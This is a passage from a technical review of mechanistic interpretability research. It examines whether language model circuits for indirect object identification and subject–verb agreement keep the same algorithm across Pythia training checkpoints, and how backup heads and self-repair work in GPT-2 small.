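Tigges and colleagues acknowledged that thresholds for role scores can be arbitrary, but argued that they applied the same thresholds at every checkpoint, so the results still show how similar the checkpoints are. This is reasonable for comparisons over time, because if a 10% threshold is too generous, it is too generous at every checkpoint and can't produce a trend.

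But a generous threshold makes the test less sensitive. The average copy score in GPT-2 small was below 20%, so some ordinary heads could pass a 10% threshold. A head that copies only 12% of names would count fully as a name-mover, and the ratio would include its whole effect as name copying even if most of that effect came from something else. Head D in the example above was easy to spot because it didn't copy names at all. If its copy score had been 12%, the ratio would have stayed at 80%.

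The S-inhibition ratio has the loosest criterion. If induction and duplicate-token scores were independent and each spread evenly around its average, half of all heads would be above average on each score and three-quarters would pass on at least one, so a ratio of 75% would be no better than chance. In practice, a few heads usually have much higher induction scores than the rest, which raises the average and lets fewer heads pass, and the inspection by hand would have removed others. But the inspection depends on judgement, and it would be hard to apply consistently at more than a hundred checkpoints.

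Tigges and colleagues report that the 10% threshold picked out a small set of heads responsible for most of the direct effect on the output. This is good evidence that the output ratio was not high simply because nearly every head qualified. For the S-inhibition ratio, they give neither the number of qualifying heads at each checkpoint nor the ratio for a random set of heads of the same size, either of which would provide a similar check. Without such a baseline, the level of the S-inhibition ratio means little on its own, and the evidence comes mostly from the fact that it didn't change.

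Thresholds can also make a small change look like a large one. If a name-mover's copy score drifted from 11% to 9%, the numerator would lose the head's entire effect even though the head had barely changed. Since the ratios showed no sharp shifts, this probably didn't happen often to heads with large effects.

Tigges and colleagues give results only for a 10% threshold. Hakimi and colleagues, who used a 10% threshold for a different measure in OLMo-7B, report that varying it within a reasonable range did not change the overall trends. Testing the three ratios at other thresholds, such as 5%, 25% and 50%, would show how much of the stability depends on the 10% threshold.

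The three conditions for S-inhibition heads overlap. Name-movers copy whatever they attend to, so if ablating part of a head's signal lowers the logit difference through the name-movers, it will usually also make them attend less to "Mary" or more to "John". A head that passes the first condition is therefore likely to pass the others. The requirement that the head carry positional information is more demanding. A high name-mover ratio shows that most of the influence on the name-movers comes from heads with a useful positional signal, but it gives less detail about how those heads work than the list of conditions suggests.

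### Changes the ratios could miss

Each ratio combines heads that do different things, so the mix could change without affecting the ratio. The output ratio is the clearest example. Suppose that at one checkpoint the name-movers have a total effect of 1.8, the copy-suppression heads 0.2 and the other heads 0.5. If the first two values swap by a later checkpoint, the output ratio is 80% both times, but the model has gone from mostly copying the name that occurs once to mostly suppressing the name that occurs twice.

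The other two ratios would not reveal the change either. The name-mover ratio is the share of earlier heads' effect on the name-movers that comes from the S-inhibition heads, so it could stay at 60% even if the name-movers contributed almost nothing to the answer. Because the copy-suppression heads don't depend on the S-inhibition signal, a shift toward them could make the two earlier steps of the circuit nearly irrelevant while both ratios stayed high. Tigges and colleagues report a single percentage for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads together. Separate percentages would show whether the balance between them had shifted.

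Very small models can solve a simplified version of the task with a similar division of labour. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes transformers without MLPs that were trained on the task using sequences of six symbols. A one-layer model with one head could not solve it, but a one-layer model with two heads and the same number of parameters solved it perfectly. One head added up information about the names, and the other suppressed the wrong alternatives. Heads in the same layer can't read each other's output, so this model can't contain a chain in which one head steers another. A model with two layers of one head each did combine information across layers. The six-symbol task is much simpler than English sentences, and the analysis covered only fully trained models. But the results show that the basic logic of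 the task has more than one solution, so a model could change its method during training.

The content of the S-inhibition signal could also change. In GPT-2 small, the signal contains both the identity and the position of the repeated name. Suppressing the name John and suppressing the name in the first position give the same answer on the standard sentences. If a model came to rely mostly on the name, its S-inhibition heads would still qualify as long as ablating the positional signal did some damage. The name-mover ratio would drop only if the heads stopped using position altogether and so failed the test.

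The S-inhibition ratio could stay at the same level even if a model changed how it detects the repeated name during training. The larger Pythia models use both duplicate-token heads and induction heads for this, while Pythia-160m doesn't use both. The ratio counts the two types together, and it is high in all of these models. Whether a move from one type to the other counts as a change of algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. The algorithm would be the same if described as "find the repeated name, steer attention away from it, copy the other one".

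A ratio just above 50% also leaves nearly half of the effect unexplained. If unclassified heads supply 45% of the effect on the name-movers at every checkpoint, they could do so by one method early in training and another later. The ratio shows only that the unexplained share didn't grow. The denominators also count only attention heads, so they omit the MLPs' own contributions. Path patching lets the MLPs recompute, so an effect that travels from one head to another through an MLP does count. But if an MLP took over part of a head's function, the remaining heads' shares could stay the same while the model relied less on all of them.

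### Effects that change sign

Because the ratios use absolute values, they could also hide a reversal in the direction of an effect. One such reversal happens while models are learning the indirect object task. *Detection Without Suppression* follows 15 training runs across two model families, three model sizes and nine variations in random seed, data or starting parameters. Accuracy in these runs fell below chance before recovering, and was 41% during the dip in Pythia-160m.

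The model already had the information it needed at that point. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, could tell with 99% accuracy whether the second "John" was a repeat. But a probe reached about 89% before the model had any training, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. A more convincing test changed the input to the computation by replacing the activity at the second "John" with its value for a name that didn't repeat. During the dip, this raised the logit difference by 0.94, so the repetition had been pushing the model towards the wrong answer. After the recovery, it lowered the logit difference by 4.13. Replacing activity at another position had no effect.

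The model therefore went from favouring the repeated name to avoiding it, using information from the same position. Tigges and colleagues' test probably doesn't cover this period, because it starts only once all the types of head are present. If it did, the S-inhibition conditions would help to detect the reversal, because a head that steered the name-movers towards "John" would not qualify and the name-mover ratio would fall. The output ratio would be less reliable, because the copy score ignores where a head attends. A head that copied "John" would still count as a name-mover, and its absolute effect would add to the ratio. The main text's extra condition, that ablating the head must lower the logit difference, would exclude such a head if Tigges and colleagues applied it. A large reversal would also show up in the model's performance, which they tracked separately and found to be broadly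 level. Ignoring the sign is therefore a bigger problem for changes that cancel out, such as one head copying "John" more strongly while another copies "Mary" more strongly.

*Detection Without Suppression* also reports that S-inhibition heads eventually contributed 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as name-movers did. If the S-inhibition heads worked only by steering the name-movers, the gap should be much smaller. Either other heads also use the S-inhibition heads' signal, or other heads compensate when the name-movers are ablated. Either way, the name-mover ratio would measure only part of what the S-inhibition heads do.

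Sentences outside the standard format could reveal some changes that the ratios don't detect. If "Mary" and "John" both occur twice, a model that suppresses the more frequent name would favor neither, whereas GPT-2 small still usually ranks the right name higher. If a model's error rate on such sentences stayed the same from one checkpoint to the next, that would be evidence that its method had too. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests the GPT-2 small circuit on variants of the prompts, including some with a repeated indirect object, but only in the finished model. Tigges and colleagues report no test of this kind on their checkpoints, and they didn't use the stricter formal tests that exist for whether a network follows a given algorithm.

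### Repeats on other tasks and models

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the three-ratio test on another task or another family of models. The test is hard to transfer because it requires a family of models with many public checkpoints and a detailed account of the circuit, which researchers need before they can decide which types of head to expect. Tigges and colleagues chose the indirect object task because it had such an account, while their other three tasks had been analyzed less thoroughly. The test also takes a lot of computation. Pythia-160m has 144 heads, so patching each one for each step of the algorithm at about 140 checkpoints takes up to 60,000 measurements, each averaged over all the prompts. Hakimi and colleagues decided that patching would take too much computation for 40 checkpoints of a model with 7 billion parameters. They could not compare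 that model's family directly with Pythia because their own method, information flow routes, doesn't work on Pythia, whose layers compute attention and MLP outputs in parallel.

Hakimi and colleagues' study comes closest to testing for the same algorithm across checkpoints in a different model family and on a different task. But the roles it assigns to heads describe which tokens each head helps to produce, not steps that pass information to each other, so the study can't show whether the model recalled the facts by the same method throughout training.

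Other work covers parts of the question. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compares copies of Pythia-14M trained from different random seeds, and reports that heads that attend to the previous token emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in each. This suggests that chance has little effect on when these heads emerge, but the paper doesn't test how heads work together. *Detection Without Suppression* includes a second model family and intervenes on the models at different points in training, but it studies how the method forms, not whether it stays the same afterwards.

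Researchers have also asked whether a model uses the same method on two tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) applies path patching to GPT-2 Medium on the indirect object task and on a task in which the model must pick one item from a list in the prompt and copy it. According to Li and Subramani, the two circuits shared 78% of their attention heads. They note that studies like this one treat shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm, an inference they doubt. In their own experiments, circuits made of heads and MLPs overlapped even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice science questions, while circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks. Overlap is therefore a poor substitute for the kind of test that Tigges and colleagues ran, because circuits that do different things can share most of their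 heads, and circuits that do the same thing can share few.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives evidence for the second possibility, though it compares inputs and not checkpoints. It finds separate circuits for inputs from different frequency bands and argues that circuits can differ in structure while having the same function. In a repeat on subject–verb agreement with five models, the circuits kept an average of 89.5% to 93.8% of the full model's accuracy, and the weakest kept 80.9%. When only a circuit's connections were removed, accuracy fell to 0.89% or less. These results show that each circuit is nearly sufficient for the task and that the model can't do without it, but not that the circuits go through the same steps. The study tested for shared steps on its first task with interchange interventions, which replace an internal value with its value on another input and check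 whether the output changes as the proposed method predicts. It didn't repeat this test for subject–verb agreement, so the paper's claim there is only that circuits with different structures can have the same function.

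## Subject–verb agreement: the same behaviour by a changing route

Subject–verb agreement is one of the three tasks on which Tigges and colleagues did not run their three-ratio test. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) later studied it more closely in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, following it through training in Pythia-1b and in ten copies of Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds. The models learned agreement early and kept it, while the heads and neurons behind it changed a great deal. Whether the algorithm also changed depends on how detailed its description is.

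### The task and its measures

"The key to the cabinet" should continue with "is", and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". The noun nearest the verb, "cabinet", is singular in both, so it can't determine the verb. Yao and colleagues used 16 nouns for people to generate pairs of sentences of this form, such as "The guard near the doctors", that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. They used 400 pairs to find the important components and another 192 to measure them. A model gets a pair right only if it ranks the correct verb higher in both sentences, so a model that always prefers "is" scores zero.

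Their main measure is the agreement gap. Call one sentence of a pair *b* and the other *s*, and let $\ell_b$ and $\ell_s$ be the verb forms that fit them. The gap is the average log ratio of the two verbs' probabilities, calculated on each sentence:

$$G^{b} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(\ell_b \mid b)}{p(\ell_s \mid b)}\right], \qquad G^{s} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(\ell_b \mid s)}{p(\ell_s \mid s)}\right]$$

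This is the logit difference between the two verbs, averaged over pairs. In the fully trained Pythia-1b, $G^b$ is 3.48, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. $G^s$ is −3.48, because the other sentence requires the other verb.

To find out how much a set of components *C* matters, Yao and colleagues changed its output in two ways. For necessity, they mean-ablated it. For sufficiency, they ran the model on *b* but gave *C* the output it has on *s*:

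$$\text{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^{b}}, \qquad \text{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}$$

Necessity is 100% if ablating *C* removes the preference for the right verb. Sufficiency is 100% if swapping *C* alone does as much as swapping the subject. In the finished model, ablating head 7 in layer 13 (L13 H7) lowers the gap from 3.48 to 1.15, a necessity of 67%. Swapping its output moves the gap to −1.25, which is 68% of the way to −3.48, a sufficiency of 68%.

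Both tests intervene on the circuit, whereas the 80% rule that Tigges and colleagues used ablates everything outside it. Yao and colleagues chose to test sufficiency instead because, when the candidate is a single head, it is hard to say what should count as outside.

### Early learning and later reorganization

Up to step 512, the models always preferred the singular verb, and each got less than 2% of pairs right. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the ten copies of Pythia-410m had a median accuracy of 96.9%, and Pythia-1b had reached 99.0%. By the end of training, these had fallen to 91.7% and 94.8%. The agreement gap barely changed in Pythia-410m (3.35 to 3.39) and rose slightly in Pythia-1b.

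The behaviour was therefore stable but not identical throughout training. Pythia-1b's accuracies correspond to two failures in 192 pairs at step 2,000 and ten at the end. The later failures came in sentences where the nearby noun differed in number from the subject. Yao and colleagues call the decline somewhat mysterious and suggest that the model may be making the verb agree with the wrong noun.

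They then looked inside the MLPs, each of which consists of many small units called neurons. Pythia-1b has about 131,000 of them across its layers. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject's position with relevance patching, which here multiplies a neuron's activity by the rate at which the agreement gap changes with it. They counted how many of the top-ranked neurons it took for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50%. They also scored every head at the final position by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. In Pythia-1b, the results were:

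| Training step | Subject neurons needed | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | below 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The neuron counts are estimates, because Yao and colleagues tested only powers of two and interpolated between them. A difference such as 41 against 31 may mean little, but the fall from 555 is far too large for interpolation to explain. The neurons that remained had mostly mattered before. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the set at the end.

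L15 H7 had the highest score at step 2,000, but by the end of training it had almost no effect and L13 H7 accounted for most of the behaviour. The replacement was gradual, and at step 18,000 both heads and a third, L15 H2, had scores above 15%. L15 H2 lost about half its score and kept a secondary role.

Pythia-410m showed the same pattern with more variation. In the eight copies whose training went smoothly, the number of subject neurons needed fell from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end, though in two of them it rose again late in training. Yao and colleagues also report that no model had the same three leading heads at steps 2,000 and 143,000. This makes the change look larger than it is, because the third head can matter very little. In Pythia-1b it scored 7% at the earlier step and 6% at the later one. The leading head is a better guide, and it changed in Pythia-1b and in six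 of the ten copies of Pythia-410m.

Four copies lost neurons even though their leading head stayed the same. In one, L19 H15 led at both steps while the number of subject neurons fell from 462 to 6. A circuit can evidently shrink without changing its main head. The timing in Pythia-1b also supports this, since the neuron count had already dropped by more than 90% at step 8,000, when L15 H7 still scored twice as high as L13 H7.

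Two copies of Pythia-410m, seeds 3 and 4, went through sudden jumps in training loss, and their circuits became more diffuse at exactly those points. In seed 3, the jump came at around step 83,000 and did not harm agreement. The model needed 12 subject neurons at step 50,000 and 30 at the end, with none in common. In seed 4, the jump came at around step 123,000, and the model lost much of its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects and had to relearn it. It needed 35 neurons at step 50,000 and 255 at the end, with one in common. Yao and colleagues think training ended before seed 4's circuit could shrink again.

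Seed 3 shows the most complete replacement of neurons in the study. In the runs without a jump in loss, the later neurons were largely a subset of the earlier ones, so the final circuit could be seen as a trimmed version of the first. In seed 3, the model kept its behaviour, but its later circuit contained none of the earlier neurons.

### Neurons and the heads that read them

Yao and colleagues also tested which head each neuron's effect passes through. For a neuron at the subject, they swapped its activity for its value on the other sentence and measured the sufficiency. They then repeated this while holding one head's input from that position fixed. The part of the effect that disappears must have travelled through that head. For neurons at the final position, they did the reverse, swapping the head and restoring the neuron.

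Early in training, most of the effects of the 32 top-ranked neurons at each checkpoint went through L15 H7. As L13 H7 grew stronger, those in layers before L13 sent their effects through both heads, and by the end most were aligned with L13 H7. Yao and colleagues describe this as the neurons following the heads.

The subject neurons may not need to change for this to happen. If L13 H7 begins to read a signal that is already in the residual stream, the measured route of every neuron that contributes to that signal changes too. Neurons in layers 1 to 12 can feed either head, so the reorganization could mostly be one head learning to use an existing signal while another stops using it.

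### The circuit at the end of training

Yao and colleagues built a small circuit by hand for the fully trained Pythia-1b. They collected 21 candidate neurons, mostly from the relevance-patching ranking, and dropped three whose removal made little difference. The resulting circuit has 18 neurons and one head.

Ten of the neurons act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, and detect plurals. One neuron in layer 9, for example, has an average activity of 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on other words. L13 H7 carries the information to the final position, where eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 act on the choice of verb. Three of them promote the right form and five work against it, much like the negative name-movers in GPT-2 small. Ablating all five widens the agreement gap by about 25%.

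Ablating the whole circuit lowers the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%, and swapping it moves the gap to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83%. The head, L13 H7, reaches 67% necessity and 68% sufficiency by itself, and the 18 neurons add 11 and 15 percentage points. Yao and colleagues tested the same head with all the neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, and got 83% and 88%.

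They narrowed the head's role further with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in a component's output so that swapping only the value along that direction changes the model's answer. A single direction out of the head's 256 dimensions had a necessity and a sufficiency of 71%, slightly more than the whole head. Ablating the other 255 dimensions did not reduce the gap.

The circuit also worked on sentences that Yao and colleagues had not used to find it. Its sufficiency was 82% on 80 pairs based on Wikipedia sentences, 82% with 13 new subject nouns and 85% with 36 new verbs. When they added an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency fell to 42%, although the model's own agreement gap was just as large. The model must choose the verb in these sentences partly in some other way, perhaps with different neurons at the final position.

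Yao and colleagues do not claim that the circuit is complete. L15 H2 and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number, and choosing the neurons involved several judgement calls. They left out the first MLP because ablating it damaged the model's predictions much more than ablating a later one.

### The case for the same algorithm

Yao and colleagues say that a minimal circuit for agreement must register the subject's number, carry it to the position before the verb, and choose the matching verb form. At this level of description, Pythia-1b probably used one algorithm throughout. At both training step 2,000 and step 143,000, neurons at the subject held its number, a few late heads moved that information, and the verb agreed with the subject.

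*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) reports the same three steps in Google's Gemma models. In Gemma 2B, one head writes the subject's number along a single direction in the residual stream, and neurons in the MLPs of the same and later layers read it. The most important neuron raises the logits of plural verbs when its activity is positive and of singular verbs when it is negative. The head is labelled L13 H7, like the one in Pythia-1b, but the two are unrelated. Gemma 7B uses L22 H6 for the same purpose, and Gemma 2 2B uses L19 H3.

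The three-step description is weak evidence, however, because it would fit almost any model that solved the task. The subject and the verb are at different positions, and only attention heads move information between positions. Any transformer that makes the two agree must therefore pick up the number at the subject, move it with one or more heads and use it to choose the verb form. Finding these steps at two checkpoints shows little more than that the model solved the task at both.

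A more specific description would be better evidence, because it could turn out to be false. Ferrando and Costa-jussà say that the number travels along a single direction, whereas a model could have used separate signals for English and Spanish. When they added the direction they had found in English sentences to the head's output on Spanish sentences, Gemma 2B switched from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting it switched the verbs from plural to singular. In Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues showed that a single direction carries the number in the final circuit, but they report no such test on L15 H7 at step 2,000. If that head had also used a single direction, we would have stronger grounds for saying that the method had stayed the same.

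### The case for a different algorithm

The most obvious difference is in how the model chooses the verb. Early in training, the main head, L15 H7, carried the number and chose the verb in one operation. It is in the last layer of Pythia-1b, and because the heads and MLP of each layer work in parallel, no neuron can read its output. It could only act on the logits directly. L13 H7 has two layers after it, and the finished circuit includes eight neurons in those layers that read the number and adjust the verb. By the end of training, these neurons had taken over at least part of choosing the verb, although L13 H7 can still write to the logits directly.

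The relevance patching scores fit this. At step 2,000, the strongest neuron at the final position scored 0.01, about a fifth as much as the strongest neuron at the subject. At the end of training, the strongest neuron at the final position scored 0.69, compared with 0.40 for the strongest at the subject. A single neuron's score rises when an effect becomes concentrated in fewer neurons, but concentration alone would not explain why the final position overtook the subject.

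The route between positions changed too. Yao and colleagues swapped what each head reads from one position at a time. At step 2,000, L15 H7 and L15 H2 took the number almost entirely from the subject. L13 H7 came to read it from the preposition as well ("near" in "The guard near the doctors"). The effect of reading from the preposition was about a twentieth of the effect of reading from the subject at step 8,000, and about half by the end of training. The preposition is the same word in both sentences of a pair, so some earlier head must have moved the number there. The finished model therefore moves some of the information directly and some in two stages.

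The early circuit was also much more diffuse. It took 555 neurons to produce half the effect, whereas ten plural detectors account for much of it later. The early neurons may have responded to many different weak clues to grammatical number, in which case the model's method changed. Or most may have been weaker copies of the same detector, in which case the model kept the same method with fewer copies. Yao and colleagues describe what individual neurons respond to only in the finished circuit, so their results fit either explanation.

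They did not test whether the algorithm stayed the same. Necessity and sufficiency show which components matter at each checkpoint, and the routing analysis shows which ones work together, but neither compares the algorithm across checkpoints, as the three-ratio test was designed to do. They hypothesize that the early circuit forms partly by chance, out of features that happen to help with agreement, and then serves as a scaffold for a sparser and more specialized one. They leave how and why this happens to future work.

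### How much detail the description includes

The verdict on Pythia-1b changes with the description:

| Description | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb chosen | Agrees with the subject in nearly all pairs | Agrees in slightly fewer | Nearly |
| Three steps | Register, carry, choose | Register, carry, choose | Yes |
| Path of the number | From the subject | From the subject, and also through the preposition | In part |
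| Choice of the verb | Main head acts on the logits | Neurons after the main head also take part | In part |
| Main head | L15 H7 | L13 H7 | No |
| Subject neurons for half the effect | About 555 | About 31 | No |

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) shows that there is no neutral level of detail at which to judge whether two models use the same algorithm. If any description is allowed, two models that give the same outputs on a task can both be described as a single box that turns the input into the output. All models that behave alike then have the same algorithm, and the term adds nothing to "same behaviour". At the other extreme, a complete description of a circuit is the circuit itself, so only an exact copy has the same algorithm. A claim that two models use the same algorithm therefore has content only if it specifies a level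 of detail between these extremes.

Computer scientists face the same problem with ordinary programs. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise, all-purpose definition of "the same algorithm" exists. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger, while modern versions divide and keep the remainder. For 48 and 18, subtraction gives 30, 12 and then 6, while division gives remainders of 12 and then 6. Most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm, but a programmer who cares about speed, or whose processor cannot divide, has reason to treat them as different.

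On this view, the right level of detail depends on what the description is for. A linguist who wants to know whether Pythia-1b tracks the subject or just copies the number of the nearest noun needs only the three steps, but an engineer who wants to change the model's choice of verb needs to know which heads are involved. An intervention on L15 H7 that worked well at step 2,000 would do almost nothing at the end of training, because the head's score had fallen from 49% to 4%.

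Blass and colleagues also point out that many small changes can add up to a new algorithm even if none of them seems to create one. Quicksort starts by picking an element to split the list around, and some versions pick the median of three elements. Using five instead is a minor change, and so is each further increase. But once the median covers the whole list, finding it is nearly as much work as sorting, and few people would still call the result ordinary quicksort. The handover in Pythia-1b was similarly gradual. L13 H7 rose from 12% to 22%, 41%, 55% and 67% over the checkpoints in the first table, and no single step marks where a new route took over.

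Philosophers of mind have a related dispute about whether the same mental state can occur in very different brains. Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that the apparent success of this idea comes from faulty method. As The Brains Blog's *What is "the grain problem"?* explains, defenders describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely, so one mental state seems to have many physical forms. "Same algorithm, different heads" can involve the same mismatch. If the components are described as coarsely as the steps, they hardly change either. In the ten copies of Pythia-410m, the leading head at the end of training was always in the last third of the layers, on average 83% of the way through the model, and in Pythia-1b it was 81% of the way. At both step 2,000 and step 143,000, a late head carries the subject's grammatical number. When the steps are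 described in as much detail as the heads, they change too.

Sun and Toneva also devised a test that could be applied here without anyone writing the algorithm down. To compare two models, they make variants of each by ablating heads outside its circuit, assuming this leaves the algorithm intact. They then check whether each variant's internal vectors are closer to those of its own model than to those of the other. Their score, congruity, is near 1 if the variants are no closer to their own model than to the other, and 0 if they are always closer to their own. On a simple task with known solutions, four programs that sort a list averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with two programs that look for duplicates.

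On the indirect object task, the scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between them. Tigges and colleagues had found most of the same roles in both families, so how similar the models appear also depends here on the level of detail. The low score between families is hard to interpret, though, because GPT-2 and Pythia differ in architecture and training data, and their internal vectors could differ for reasons unrelated to the task. Two checkpoints of Pythia-1b would at least share an architecture. But 141,000 steps of training change a model's internal vectors in many ways, so researchers would need a control task whose method is known to have stayed the same before they could attribute a low score to a change in how the model handles agreement.

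## Backup heads, self-repair and the Hydra effect

Researchers can see one head take over another's function without comparing checkpoints. If they ablate all three name-mover heads in the fully trained GPT-2 small, the model still scores "Mary" above "John" by nearly the usual margin. The parameters are the same with and without the ablation, so the model must already have other ways of producing the answer.

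Ablating a head may do little damage because other heads share its role. All three name-movers copy "Mary" in the intact model, so ablating one removes only its own contribution. The model may also have a backup head, which matters little until the usual heads are gone. Finally, a later component with a different function may change its output in a way that happens to help. Head (10,7) lowers the logit of "Mary" because the name-movers have raised it. Without the name-movers it has less to suppress, so the logit falls by less than they had added.

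| | Intact model | After ablating the main heads |
|---|---|---|
| Head that shares the role | Supplies part of the effect | Supplies the same amount as before |
| Backup head | Supplies little | Supplies some of what the ablated heads did |
| Component that opposes the answer | Lowers the right answer's logit | Lowers it less |

Backup heads and opposing components change their output in response to the ablation, so both are forms of self-repair. Heads that share a role don't change their output, but they can still count as redundant, depending on the measure. For example, if three heads each add 1 to the logit difference, ablating one lowers the difference by 1, but the model still ranks "Mary" above "John".

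### Direct and total effects

Researchers separate these cases by measuring a head's importance in two ways. The head's direct effect is how much its output adds to the correct token's logit while every other component keeps its normal output. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the head and let all later components recompute. If no later component depended on the head, the two effects would be the same size.

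Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between them:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the actual change in the correct token's logit, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 removes that contribution, so $\Delta\text{DE}$ is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

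The definition suits heads near the output. An S-inhibition head adds little to the logits itself, but ablating it makes the name-mover heads attend more to the wrong name, so its total effect is much larger than its direct effect. The formula then gives a negative number, which Rushing and Nanda treat as downstream breakage rather than repair. If an ablation causes both breakage and repair, they partly cancel, and the formula gives only the net effect.

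### The backup name-movers in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads while checking that they had not missed any name-movers. They mean-ablated all three known name-movers at once and expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%. They then repeated path patching on the ablated model and labelled the eight heads with the largest direct effects on the output "backup name-movers". In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like name-movers. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one mostly copied the first "John", and one copied the second "John", apparently because it tracks the subjects of clauses.

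Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how far these eight heads can stand in for the three name-movers. They used zero ablation and a single sentence template, on which GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 2.57. The table compares the loss from ablating several heads at once to the sum of the losses from ablating each one alone.

| Heads ablated | Sum of separate losses | Loss when ablated together |
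|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup name-movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating either group lowers the logit difference by about 0.3, or a little over a tenth. Ablating both lowers it by 1.30, 1.9 times the sum of the separate reductions. Random sets of eleven heads showed no such excess. Each group evidently masks the other's importance, so a researcher who ablated heads one at a time would conclude that none of the eleven mattered much. The model also keeps about half of its logit difference with all eleven ablated, so other parts of it must also contribute to the preference for "Mary".

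Gong and colleagues also added up the direct effects on the logit difference before and after ablating the name-movers:

| | Intact model | Name-movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name-movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |

The name-movers contribute 2.52 to the logit difference, yet removing them lowers it by only 0.28. The backups compensate for less than half of that lost contribution. The other 133 heads compensate for slightly more than the backups do, and they include the two negative name-movers, (10,7) and (11,10), which lower the logit for "Mary" in the intact model.

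The table also shows that the backups are only partly dormant, since together they contribute more than a fifth as much as the name-movers before the ablation. An individual backup can contribute much less. Head (10,6), for example, has a direct effect of 0.07 in the intact model and 0.21 after the ablation.

Two heads on Wang and colleagues' list, (9,0) and (9,7), cannot respond to the ablation. They are in the same layer as the name-movers (9,6) and (9,9) and one layer before (10,0), so they do not receive the output of any of the ablated heads. They are better described as minor heads that share the name-movers' role. The list could include heads of both kinds because Wang and colleagues chose the eight by the size of their direct effects after the ablation, not by how much those effects had grown.

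To check that the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues ablated the name-movers and held the eight backups at the outputs they have in the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Doing the same with eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, but the drop varied so much between runs that it could be noise.

The backups' response also grows gradually. When Gong and colleagues ablated one, two and then all three name-movers, the size of the backups' output rose by 3%, 8% and 15%, while the output of random heads rose by less than 1%. This suggests that the backups take part in the same computation to varying degrees, with no threshold at which they switch on.

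### Why scores from the intact model can miss a backup

Most methods for finding circuits, including the EAP-IG method that Tigges and colleagues used, score components by their importance in the intact model. Gong and colleagues proved that such a score can be the same for a backup head and a head that does nothing. Their proof covers any score that depends only on a head's activity, the rate at which the output changes with that activity, and the effect of ablating the head alone.

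The proof is a small example. Suppose the logit difference is

$$\big[q + (1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w$$

where *q* is 1 when the name-movers are present and 0 when researchers ablate them. The activity of a backup head *b* is $a_b$, which is normally 1 and falls to 0 under ablation, and *w* is the size of the contribution, say 2. A useless head *n* also has an activity of 1 but does not appear in the formula.

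| Heads ablated | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| *b* | 2 |
| *n* | 2 |
| Name-movers | 2 |
| Name-movers and *n* | 2 |
| Name-movers and *b* | 0 |

While the name-movers are present, *q* is 1 and the term containing $a_b$ disappears. Ablating *b* or changing its activity slightly then has no effect, so its gradient-based score is also zero. Heads *b* and *n* look identical until researchers ablate the name-movers, after which only *b* keeps the logit difference at 2.

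Wang and colleagues had used a similar case to explain why faithfulness is not enough. If a model has two identical circuits and needs only one, a researcher who finds one can reproduce the model's behaviour with it and may never look for the other. They doubted that training would produce perfect duplicates, but thought redundancy was more likely in studies of a narrow task, because heads that overlap on one kind of sentence may do different work on other text.

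The proof shows only that intact-model scores can fail. It assumes that the backup head is perfectly dormant, but the backup heads in GPT-2 small are not. It also covers only information about one head at a time.

### Finding backups by ablating twice

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), measures each head's ablation effect in the intact model and again after ablating a chosen set of main heads. The score is the growth between the two:

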